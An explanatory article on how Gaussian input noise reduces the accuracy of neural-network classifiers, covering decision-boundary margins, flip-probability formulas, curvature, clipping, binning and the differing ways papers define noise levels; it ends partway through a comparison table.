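# Gaussian input noise in neural-network classifiers: how it lowers accuracy and what preprocessing can do about it

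## Classifiers, Gaussian noise and binning: what the terms mean

A neural-network classifier is a program that takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or a patient's measurements, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers fit the program to examples with known answers and then use it on new inputs, which often contain small random errors from the instruments that recorded them. Gaussian noise is the standard mathematical model of such errors. A classifier that does well on clean inputs can make many more mistakes on noisy ones. One remedy that needs little computation is binning, which replaces each number with the interval it falls in, so that many small errors disappear before they reach the network. Binning also discards information, which can itself lower accuracy.

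### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function f that takes a vector x of features, the numbers that describe an input, and assigns it a class. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, used two data sets that are common in this field. The Wisconsin breast cancer data set has 569 samples in two classes (disease or no disease), each described by 30 features that measure the shape and texture of cell nuclei. MNIST has 70,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, so it has 784 features, each a brightness between 0 and 1.

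A neural network computes the class from the features through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it, often one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The network that Levene and Harris used for digits has three layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons between its 784 inputs and its ten outputs.

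To set the weights, the training algorithm runs a batch of labelled examples through the network, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, so the same input always gets the same answer.

A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, so it divides the space of inputs into regions. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one class to another. For example, a classifier with a single feature might predict "ill" above 0.5 and "healthy" below, which puts its boundary at 0.5. With two features the boundary is usually a line or curve in a plane, and with 784 it is a surface in too many dimensions to draw. An input's distance from the boundary is called its margin. In the single-feature example, a patient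 at 0.48 has a margin of 0.02, so an error of +0.03 changes the prediction to "ill". The same error would not change the prediction for a patient at 0.20.

Developers keep some labelled examples, called test data, out of training to check that the network has not just memorised the examples it was trained on. Clean accuracy is the share of noise-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Levene and Harris held back a quarter of the breast cancer samples, and their network classified 97.2% of them correctly. Their networks reached 97.9% on digits and 85.3% on a smaller set of heart disease records.

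Accuracy can overstate how well a classifier performs when one class is rare. If 90 patients in 100 are healthy, a program that predicts "healthy" for everyone scores 90%. Ibias, Capała and colleagues (2024) therefore compute balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, on which that program would score 50%. *Improving Noise Robustness through Abstractions and its Impact on Machine Learning*, their paper, contains the most direct test of binning.

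### Adding Gaussian noise

To add Gaussian noise to an input is to add a separate random number to each feature:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here xᵢ is the clean value of feature i, x̃ᵢ is the noisy value, and N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. About 68% of draws fall within one σ of zero, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. The draws are independent, so knowing the error in one feature doesn't help predict the error in another.

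Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, its clean value is 0.37, and σ is 0.1, or 10% of the range. The noisy value then falls between 0.27 and 0.47 about two times in three. An MNIST digit gets 784 such draws at once. Around 250 of its pixels will move by more than one σ, and on average about two will move by more than three. (A bare "σ = 0.1" means little until one knows the units, and papers differ in the units they use.)

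Accuracy under noise is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly after noise is added, averaged over random draws because a single draw can give an unusually high or low result. Ibias and colleagues, for instance, ran their comparison of noisy and clean data ten times and averaged the results. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes this accuracy from stability, which is how often the network gives the noisy input the same class as the clean one. A network can be stable but inaccurate if it gives both inputs the same wrong class.

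Images need one more step, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. *ConwayNet* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to scale the pixels to [0, 1], add the noise, clip anything outside that interval to its nearest edge, and round down to one of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. After clipping, the noise is no longer quite Gaussian or centred on zero. Half of all draws would push a pure black pixel below zero, and clipping cancels those, so black areas get brighter by about 0.4σ on average. At σ = 0.38, a middling severity in *ConwayNet*, that is 0.15 of the full brightness range.

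### Where the Gaussian model fits, and where it fits badly

Measurements from any instrument contain noise of roughly this kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate Gaussian noise in photographs with low light. Ibias and colleagues give the example of wearable health devices, which must be in a very specific position on the body to work as intended, but which wearers seldom keep there for long. A Gaussian distribution is a natural first guess for measurement error because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards one, whatever the distribution of each error.

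A loose wristband, however, may make the wearable read too low for an hour, and an error that keeps its sign is a bias rather than a series of independent draws around zero. Ibias and colleagues distinguish deterministic noise from random noise, and they add the random kind in their experiments. Most of the evidence on this subject also comes from researchers adding noise to clean data sets. This lets them know the true values and set σ exactly, but their results apply to a real sensor only to the extent that its errors resemble the artificial noise.

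Missing values are the clearest example of a data problem that Gaussian noise doesn't describe. When a medical sensor fails, there is no reading for noise to alter. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) treat missing values separately from inaccurate ones and fill each gap with a placeholder outside the feature's normal domain, such as −1 for an age.

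Gaussian noise is also a poor model of outliers. A Gaussian draw lands more than five σ from zero only about once in 1.7 million tries, but entering a height in metres in a column of centimetres makes the value 100 times too small. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) lists such unit errors among the common faults of real tables, along with scaling errors and swapped values.

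The values of categorical features are names, not quantities, so adding a small number to one, such as a blood group, is meaningless. Levene and Harris leave these features untouched because changing one, such as gender, would alter the meaning of the whole record. Researchers who do want to corrupt a categorical feature replace its value with a different category at random, as in one of the set-ups of *QuAIL* (2026). That paper also drops two simplifying assumptions about numerical noise: in some of its tests, errors grow with the size of the value, and in some, an error in one feature makes errors in the others of the same row more likely.

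Even photographs can contain other kinds of noise that behave differently from Gaussian noise. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete packets, and it increases with brightness. Under the formula in *ConwayNet*, if the noise in a white pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise in a pixel at a quarter of full brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a black pixel has no noise. Impulse noise turns a few pixels fully black or fully white and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is more like an outlier than a measurement error.

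*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) uses "additive" for a mixture, (1 − p) times the clean value plus p times the noise. Raising p therefore increases the noise and shrinks the signal. In the definition above, the signal stays at full strength however large σ becomes.

### Wrong labels, noisy weights and adversaries

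Labels can also contain noise. A radiologist who marks a healthy scan as diseased creates label noise, also called class noise, while errors in the features are called attribute noise. *Enabling Smart Data* (2017) reports that researchers generally consider class noise more harmful to learning and have developed more methods against it. The studies of input noise exclude label noise. Ibias and colleagues assume that noise may affect any feature but never the label, and Tahmassebpur and colleagues keep every label correct even when they corrupt more than 90% of the input.

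Noise can also occur inside the network. Analogue chips store weights as physical quantities, such as electrical conductance, that fluctuate. Engineers also add noise deliberately during training. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that add it to weights, hidden layers, outputs and gradients as well as to inputs. Noise in the weights moves the decision boundary rather than the input, so results about one kind of noise do not automatically apply to the other.

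The most confusing distinction is between random noise, which is drawn without regard to its effect on the classifier, and an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that someone chooses in order to cause an error. IEEE's *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes the typical result as an input that looks harmless to a human reviewer but that the model misclassifies. The attacker can use the network's weights to compute the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest, then change the input in that direction.

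Hendrycks and Dietterich measure robustness to random corruptions by averaging accuracy over the corruptions that are likely to occur in nature, whereas adversarial robustness is measured by the worst case among all changes δ smaller than some limit b. A classifier can do well on average and terribly in the worst case, because the damaging directions may be so few that random noise hardly ever points in one of them.

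So showing that a method protects against Gaussian noise does not show that it resists adversarial attacks. Ibias and colleagues blur this distinction when they list adversarial attacks among the situations represented by their experiment, which uses clean training data and noisy test data. The noise in that experiment is random, and they leave the effect of binning on attacks to future work. The two kinds of robustness are still somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already bypassed, still made networks' predictions considerably more stable under ordinary perturbations.

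### Preprocessing and binning

Preprocessing is any fixed operation on the features before they enter the network, such as smoothing an image or, more commonly, rescaling the values. Ibias and colleagues rescale by subtracting each raw feature's minimum and dividing by its range, so that all values lie between 0 and 1 and a feature in the thousands does not outweigh one in the hundredths. Developers have to choose the settings using the training data and then apply the same settings to every later input. Otherwise, the network will receive numbers that mean something different from those it learned on.

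Binning divides the range of a feature into intervals, called bins, and replaces each value by the bin it falls in. The borders between bins are the cut-points, and n bins need n − 1 of them. Papers also call the procedure discretisation, quantisation or, in the case of Ibias and colleagues, abstraction. They bin each feature separately, since cut-points that suit an age would be useless for a blood cell count. (Camera makers use "binning" for something else, the merging of neighbouring pixels into one.)

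Binning removes some of the errors that noise causes and enlarges others. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, the earlier value of 0.37 falls in the fourth bin, which runs from 0.3 to 0.4. The network then receives the bin's number, 4, or perhaps its midpoint, 0.35, instead of 0.37. If noise adds 0.02, the value becomes 0.39, which is still in the fourth bin, so the network's input does not change. If noise adds 0.04, the value becomes 0.41, which is in the fifth bin. That bin's midpoint is 0.45, so noise of 0.04 changes a midpoint input by 0.10.

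Binning also discards information. In the same example, clean values of 0.31 and 0.39 both become a 4, so if the true boundary between ill and healthy is at 0.35, no network can recover the difference from that feature. Finer bins lose less information, but they also absorb less noise. The 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file are already bins, but they are so narrow (about 0.004 of the range) that noise of any noticeable size moves a value out of its bin.

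Some evidence suggests that the mechanism works outside the toy example. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes a model for tables, built from threshold rules rather than neurons, in which noise matters only if it moves a value across a threshold. Its developers added noise of half a feature's standard deviation to half of the numerical test entries. The model's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.036 for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. But XGBoost's trees also split on thresholds, so thresholds alone cannot explain the gap.

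For neural networks, three questions are open: how much a given level of noise lowers accuracy, what the loss depends on besides σ, and which kinds of preprocessing recover some of it and how much they lower accuracy on clean inputs. Ibias and colleagues expected binning to reduce accuracy because it discards information, but they report an "almost negligible" loss in experiments on two-class tabular data with noise of at most 10% of each feature's range.

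## How noise carries an input across the decision boundary

How much accuracy a classifier loses at a given noise level depends mainly on how far its inputs lie from the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, whose boundary is a straight line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions, the chance that noise changes a prediction has an exact formula. The formula also works as an approximation for neural networks where their boundaries are flat enough, as they often are near a typical input.

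### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so the boundary is where the score is zero. The margin of an input is δ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and dividing by it converts a score into a distance.

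Adding noise ε to the input changes the score to f(x) + w·ε. The extra term, w·ε, is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws, so it is itself Gaussian with mean zero. The variances of independent draws add up, which gives it a variance of σ²‖w‖² and a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. The label flips if this term has the opposite sign to f(x) and is larger. That takes a draw of more than |f(x)| / (σ‖w‖) standard deviations, which is δ/σ, in one particular direction. Therefore

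P(flip) = Φ(−δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z.

Suppose there are two features with weights 3 and 4, and an input has a score of 2.5. Then ‖w‖ is 5, so the margin is 2.5/5 = 0.5. If the noise has σ = 0.1, in the same units as the features, it must move the input at least five standard deviations toward the boundary to flip the classification, which happens about 0.00003% of the time. With σ = 0.25, two standard deviations are enough, and the probability of a flip is 2.3%. With σ = 0.5, one is enough, and the probability is 16%, more than 500,000 times what it was at σ = 0.1.

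*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) gives the same formula for two classes and extends it to more. With ten classes, the noisy input has to stay on the correct side of nine boundaries at once. Adding the nine flip probabilities would count draws that cross several boundaries more than once, so the extended formula replaces Φ with the joint distribution function of several correlated Gaussian variables.

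### Why random noise does less harm than an attack of the same size

The squared length of the noise vector is the sum of the squares of its d random draws, one for each feature. Each square averages σ², so the vector is about σ√d long. For an MNIST digit, √d is 28, so noise with σ = 0.1 of the brightness range has a length of about 2.8. If the digit is 0.5 from a linear classifier's boundary, the noise moves it more than five times that distance, but the chance of a flip is only 0.00003%. An adversary could flip the label with a change only slightly longer than 0.5.

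Any noise vector has a part perpendicular to the decision boundary and a part parallel to it. Only the perpendicular part can move an input across the boundary, and its signed length has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of features, d. As d grows, the noise vector gets longer, but almost all of the extra length is parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, used linear and quadratic classifiers to show that robustness to random noise is clearly distinct from robustness to attacks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to classifiers with gently curved boundaries. They proved that a perturbation in a random direction typically has to be about √d times the margin (the distance to the nearest boundary) to change the label, where d is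 the number of input dimensions. For ImageNet photographs, √d is around 400.

The flip probability depends only on δ/σ, not on the number of features d, so at a fixed σ extra features don't in themselves protect a classifier. The √d factor comes from comparing random noise with an attack of the same total length.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can choose the worst change, but only within m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a change of about √(d/m) times the margin. With 1% of the directions available, that is about ten times the margin, which may still be too small for a person to see in a photograph. They tested this prediction on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. The change needed was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size, even when the attacker had only 1% of the directions. They did not test a single random direction,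 for which the theory allows a much wider spread.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that the decision boundary looks far from the input in most random cross-sections of the input space, and that fooling a typical network takes noise with a very large variance. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) points out that this apparent robustness can hide vulnerability to attacks.

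### From one input to an accuracy curve

Inputs in a test set have different margins, so the accuracy under noise is the average of each input's probability of being classified correctly. That probability is Φ(δ/σ) if the classifier gets the input right without noise, and Φ(−δ/σ) if it gets it wrong.

The table shows an invented test set of 100 inputs, all of which a linear classifier gets right without noise. Twenty have a margin of 0.2, sixty a margin of 0.5 and twenty a margin of 1.0.

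| σ (same units as the margin) | Correct at margin 0.2 | Correct at margin 0.5 | Correct at margin 1.0 | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.25 | 78.8% | 97.7% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 57.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 69.9% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 69.1% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 55.4% |

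Raising σ from 0 to 0.1 lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by more than 16 points, while going from 2 to 4 lowers it by only about 5. The curve starts flat because Gaussian distributions have thin tails. When σ is below a quarter of an input's margin, the chance of a flip is under 0.004%. The curve becomes steep when σ is comparable to the margins of many inputs. For a single input, the flip probability rises fastest at σ = δ/√2, about 0.71 of the margin. The curve levels off because very strong noise puts an input on either side of the boundary about equally often, so accuracy with two classes can't fall much below 50%. With ten equally common classes the floor is about 10%, since the prediction then has almost nothing to do with the input.

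The curve often starts flat, but not always. If many correctly classified inputs lie very close to the boundary, even weak noise flips some of them. Weak noise also corrects some errors by pushing misclassified inputs across the boundary. If as many inputs lie just on the wrong side as just on the right side, the two effects roughly cancel. Levene and Harris similarly expect the error at small σ to fluctuate around its noise-free value. They model their measured error curves with the Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve used to describe growth that levels off.

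### Networks with nearly flat boundaries

This applies to a neural network only if its boundary resembles a plane in the region the noise reaches. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) made this condition precise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They take the boundary point nearest to the input, at distance δ, and draw the plane that touches the boundary there. They then place a parallel plane on either side of it, at distances (1 − γ)δ and (1 + γ)δ from the input. The boundary is "locally approximately flat" if, within some radius of the input, every point before the first plane has the input's label and every point beyond the second has a different one.

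For example, with a margin of 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the two planes are at 0.45 and 0.55. If σ is 0.25 and the noise stays within the radius, the flip probability is between 1.4% and 3.6%, compared with 2.3% for an exact plane. The radius requirement is demanding because the radius has to cover the full length of the noise vector, so "locally" means out to about √d times the margin. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the result still holds if the condition fails at a few points, as long as the condition holds with high probability.

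Their theorem also covers noise that is stronger in some features than in others, or whose errors are correlated. A covariance matrix Σ describes such noise: it lists the variance of the error in each feature and how strongly the errors in each pair of features move together. Let r be the overall length of the noise at which the label changes with probability ε. For a linear classifier and any ε below one third,

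ζ₁ · ‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖ ≤ r/δ ≤ ζ₂ · ‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖,

where Σ is scaled so that its variances sum to one, ζ₁ = √(1 / (2 ln(1/ε))) and ζ₂ = √(1 / (1 − √(3ε))). The ratio ‖√Σ w‖ / ‖w‖ is the standard deviation of this scaled noise in the direction of the boundary. The less noise there is in that direction, the more total noise it takes to change the label. With independent noise of equal strength in every feature, the factor is exactly √d.

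For a network, w becomes the gradient of the score at the nearest boundary point, where the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, and the bounds on r get somewhat wider to allow for γ. Even without that allowance, the bounds are fairly loose. At ε = 15% with equal, independent noise, they are 0.51 and 1.74 times √d·δ, while the exact linear formula gives 0.96 times √d·δ.

Franceschi and colleagues ran two tests with noise drawn uniformly from a ball around the input rather than from a Gaussian. They changed the shape of the ball to vary the noise from sparse, in a few pixels, to dense, in all of them. The first test used a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. Over 1,000 images, they measured the noise size at which 1.5% of draws changed the label. For every shape, this size stayed within the bounds and close to a simpler estimate with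 one fitted constant. In the second test, they used the constant from MNIST to predict the behaviour of VGG-19, a deep network for photographs, on 200 ImageNet images. The estimate was accurate again, although VGG-19 is far from linear. They also used the estimate to predict how coarsely one can round an image's pixel values before its label changes.

Franceschi and colleagues' only Gaussian test matched their theory less closely. They added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping the total amount the same for every photograph. Under the theory, the noise needed for a 15% flip rate is between ½√d and 2√d times the margin. VGG-19 roughly followed this, but photographs with many white pixels sometimes took more noise than the upper bound to reach that rate. The bounds assume that the direction to the boundary has no special relation to the noisy pixels.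 Franceschi and colleagues suspect that this assumption failed because white pixels are often part of the background.

### Estimating the margin from errors in noise

The linear formula also works in reverse. If a classifier makes errors on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an input, its margin is

δ = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to argue that adversarial examples are less mysterious than they seem. Their example is CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. For a linear classifier, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies that the boundary is 0.23 away from the original image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. The classifier must therefore make errors on images more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

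To test whether networks behave like linear classifiers, they found the σ at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. On a linear classifier, the distance from the image to that error would be 2.33 times that σ. For most images, the distance was close to this value in networks with ordinary training and in networks trained on noisy images. The match was weaker for a network trained on adversarial examples, whose boundaries were further away than its errors in noise implied.

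The attack can miss the nearest error, so the distances it finds are upper estimates. The formula and the attack also agree less closely on single images. For one ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the boundary with that class is 0.246 away, and the attack found it at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues ran the attack with any wrong class allowed, it found an error at only 0.024.

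They also compared networks with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a mathematical limit that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong (with μ below one half), at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No boundary with the same error rate keeps the typical noisy copy farther from an error than a flat one does. The five networks they tested were already near this limit. The limit concerns distances from noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that the clean image itself is close to an error.

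MNIST was an exception. Ford and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had trained to resist small adversarial changes to each pixel. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. The resistant network seems to have learned to threshold its inputs, turning each pixel roughly black or white, which is binning with two bins. Thresholding completely removes small changes to a pixel, but Gaussian noise at this level often pushes pixels across the threshold. Thresholding also makes the network's response highly nonlinear.

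### Which patterns in an image the noise disturbs

The margin formula treats every direction parallel to the boundary as harmless, but it doesn't describe what the harmful direction looks like. For photographs, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by treating each image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, and high-frequency patterns form its fine grain. Natural photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while independent Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first.

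Networks use that fine detail. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images with the low frequencies removed, accuracy reached 50%, even though the remaining patterns were nearly invisible to people. To see which frequencies mattered to ordinary networks, they added one wave at a time to the images, always with the same total length, and recorded the error rate. The networks were highly sensitive to waves in all but the lowest frequencies.

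On CIFAR-10, training on noisy images raised accuracy under shot noise from 67.7% to 92.3%, but lowered it from 82.3% to 57.0% on low-contrast images and from 90.0% to 71.9% on foggy images. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns. They checked this by adding random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise was in the very lowest band, but did much worse when it was in the high bands.

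Frequency only partly explains how noise affects accuracy. Yin and colleagues made an artificial noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog, but training a network on it lowered accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise was a random sum of waves, which fog is not. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) also found, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, that a network's pattern of sensitivity to different frequencies depends on the data set, the training method and the architecture.

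### Curved boundaries

If the boundary is curved, noise parallel to it at the point nearest the input can still move the input across. Suppose the noise moves an input sideways by t in a direction where the boundary has curvature κ, counted as positive if the boundary bends towards the input. The boundary is then about ½κt² closer than a plane would be. Since t² averages σ², the distance shrinks on average by about ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures over all d − 1 sideways directions.

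Tiny curvatures can therefore add up. With 3,072 features, σ = 0.1 and an average curvature of 0.01, a margin of 0.5 shrinks to an effective 0.35. The flip probability rises from 0.00003% to about 0.03%, roughly 900 times as much. An average curvature of −0.01 would widen the effective margin by the same amount and make flips rarer than the linear formula predicts.

For a single random direction, the proof by Fawzi and colleagues has a strict condition that the curvature times the margin be at most 0.2/d. They could not measure this curvature directly, so they relied on two-dimensional slices, where boundaries looked almost straight except at junctions with a third class. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that these few directions are largely the same for different images.

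In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined on CIFAR-10. The curvature was more extreme in the directions an attacker would choose than in random ones, which helps explain why the linear formula works better for random noise than one might expect. The average curvature tended to be more negative in ordinarily trained networks than in adversarially trained ones, whose boundaries were flatter. If the average is below zero, the formula overstates the harm from noise. These measurements depend on some smoothing, because the boundary of a network built from the usual ReLU neurons, which output either zero or their input unchanged, consists of flat pieces joined at sharp creases. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, the curvature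 of such a boundary is everywhere zero or undefined.

### Correlated noise

The formula Φ(−δ/σ) also assumes that errors in different features are independent. In a linear classifier with 100 equally weighted features, a margin of 0.5 and σ = 0.1, independent errors largely cancel in the score, and the flip probability is 0.00003%. If one faulty sensor adds the same error to all 100 features, the standard deviation in the direction of the boundary rises from 0.1 to 1.0, and the flip probability rises to 31%. If half of the weights were negative, with the same magnitude as the rest, the shared error would cancel completely and never flip the label.

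The covariance factor of Franceschi and colleagues covers all of these cases, but it requires knowing both Σ and the direction of the boundary, not just σ for each feature. A single wave pattern is an extreme example, since its changes to neighbouring pixels are completely predictable from one another. Yin and colleagues found that some waves lowered ImageNet accuracy from about 76% to below 30%, although these waves change each pixel of a 224 × 224 picture by only about 0.07 of the brightness range on average.

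Ford and colleagues saw a similar effect on MNIST when they confined Gaussian noise to the 100 directions in which the digits vary most. At a nominal σ of 0.3, an ordinary network was 63.3% accurate under this confined noise and 96.9% accurate under independent noise. They do not state whether they rescaled the noise after confining it, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

### Clipping to the allowed range

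Clipping brightens black pixels by about 0.4σ on average and reduces the standard deviation of their error from σ to about 0.58σ.

Clipping noisy pixels to the valid range brightens black pixels on average, and the effect on accuracy depends on the classifier's weights. Without clipping, an entirely black image with a margin of 0.5 has a 2.3% flip probability at σ = 0.25. If the positive and negative weights balance, the brightening cancels in the score, and clipping lowers that probability to about 0.03%. If 600 of the pixels have the same weight and the rest have zero weight, the brightening adds up. Even at σ = 0.1, it then moves the image by about 0.98, nearly twice the margin. The label flips almost every time if this shift is towards the boundary, and almost never if it is away from it.

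The decision boundary can also lie outside the range of valid pixel values. Paiton and colleagues searched for it along random combinations of the directions in which it was closest, and up to 60% of their searches on the ordinary network left that range before the label changed.

Saving a noisy image as a JPEG can alter the noise. Ford and colleagues tested a network that had been trained on noisy ImageNet pictures. At the strongest Gaussian noise setting of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, it classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's published JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. JPEG compression leaves faint artefacts, so the noise that reaches the network is no longer independent Gaussian noise.

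## Noise strength relative to a feature's range and spread

The flip probability Φ(−δ/σ) does not depend on the unit, as long as the margin δ and the noise level σ are both expressed in it. Noise with σ = 0.5 can make a healthy patient's body temperature in degrees Celsius look like a fever, but it makes no practical difference to an annual income in euros. By default, RapidMiner's *Add Noise*, a tool for corrupting data sets, sets the noise as a standard deviation in raw units, regardless of each feature's range, although users can set a separate level for each feature.

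### Share of the range, share of the spread, and signal-to-noise ratio

Let R be a feature's range (its maximum minus its minimum) and s its spread (its standard deviation). The noise level is then σ/R as a share of the range and σ/s as a share of the spread. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the variance of the feature with that of the noise:

σ/s = (σ/R) · (R/s) and SNR = s²/σ² = 1/(σ/s)².

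Engineers often give the SNR in decibels, 10·log₁₀(SNR), so a ratio of 100 is 20 dB and a ratio of 1 is 0 dB.

Converting noise strength from a fraction of a feature's range R to a fraction of its standard deviation s requires the ratio R/s, which depends on how the feature's values are distributed. If they are spread evenly across the range, s is R/√12, or about 0.289R, so noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the range is about 0.35s.

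Noise at the same 10% of the range does far more damage when a feature has outliers. Suppose a table holds 10,000 annual incomes. All but one lie between 0 and 110,000 euros, with a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 17,500, and the last is 1,000,000. The standard deviation of the whole column is about 20,000 euros, which is 2% of its range. Noise at 10% of the range has a σ of 100,000 euros, five times the column's standard deviation. Deleting that one record would cut the noise's σ to 11,000 euros.

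If a classifier uses only this feature, noise has a 42% chance of flipping its prediction for an input one spread from the boundary. If it uses only the evenly distributed feature, the chance is 0.2%.

| Feature | Spread as a share of the range | Noise of 10% of the range, in spreads | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common values | 0.50 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Evenly distributed | 0.29 | 0.35 | 8.3 |
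| Normally distributed, 208 rows | 0.18 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| Normally distributed, 100,000 rows | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Incomes with one extreme outlier | 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.04 |

A feature's spread cannot exceed half its range, so noise equal to 10% of the range is always at least 20% of the spread. This percentage has no upper limit, because the spread can be arbitrarily small compared with the range.

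The two normally distributed rows differ only in sample size. A larger sample is more likely to include extreme values, so the range tends to grow with the data set while the spread stays about the same. The two sample sizes are those of the Sonar and Higgs data sets that Ibias and colleagues used. If the features in both were normally distributed, noise set to the same percentage of the range would be 60% larger, relative to the spread, in Higgs than in Sonar.

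Some definitions of SNR use the mean square of the signal instead of its variance, which makes the result depend on where the scale's zero lies. For body temperatures with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, noise with σ = 0.5 °C gives an SNR of 1 by the variance and about 5,500 by the mean square. Noise stated as a percentage of each value also depends on the zero point. At 37 °C, 5% noise is 1.85 degrees if calculated in Celsius and 15.5 degrees if calculated in kelvins.

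### What "10% noise" means in different papers

Levene and Harris multiply σ by each feature's spread, so their σ = 0.1 is 10% of the spread. They alter each value with probability p, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) also scales noise by the spread. Its "budget" of 2% means that, for a feature with a spread of 1, 99.7% of the noise values fall within 0.06 of zero.

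Studies of tabular data often use the percentage for the share of values that are noisy, rather than the strength of the noise. According to SCI2S's *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, a guide by a research group in Granada, x% attribute noise means that x% of each feature's values are wrong. In the Gaussian version, the errors always have a standard deviation of 20% of the feature's range, so "10% noise" adds errors of that size to one value in ten and leaves the rest unchanged.

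KEEL's *Attribute Noise data sets*, a collection of benchmarks, uses the same kind of percentage, but its noise is not Gaussian. Each corrupted value is replaced by a random value between the feature's minimum and maximum.

*Noise Models in Classification* (Sáez, 2022) reviews 72 ways of adding noise to data sets, about a fifth of which affect only the features. Sáez found that researchers often give their noise model no name, or use one name for several models. His Gaussian model has a standard deviation of k times the feature's range, and he lists a separate one whose variance is proportional to the feature's variance.

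R Documentation's *Symmetric Gaussian attribute noise* describes a function in which the parameter "level" sets the share of values to corrupt and k sets the noise's standard deviation as a share of the feature's range (0.2 by default). In a "scaled" variant on RDocumentation, the standard deviation is the range times k times "level", so "level" controls both quantities, which makes them easy to confuse.

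The table compares five meanings of "10%" for an evenly distributed feature. Its last column gives the root-mean-square error over all values, including the unaltered ones.

| Meaning of "10%" | Values altered | Typical error in an altered value, share of range | Error over all values, share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
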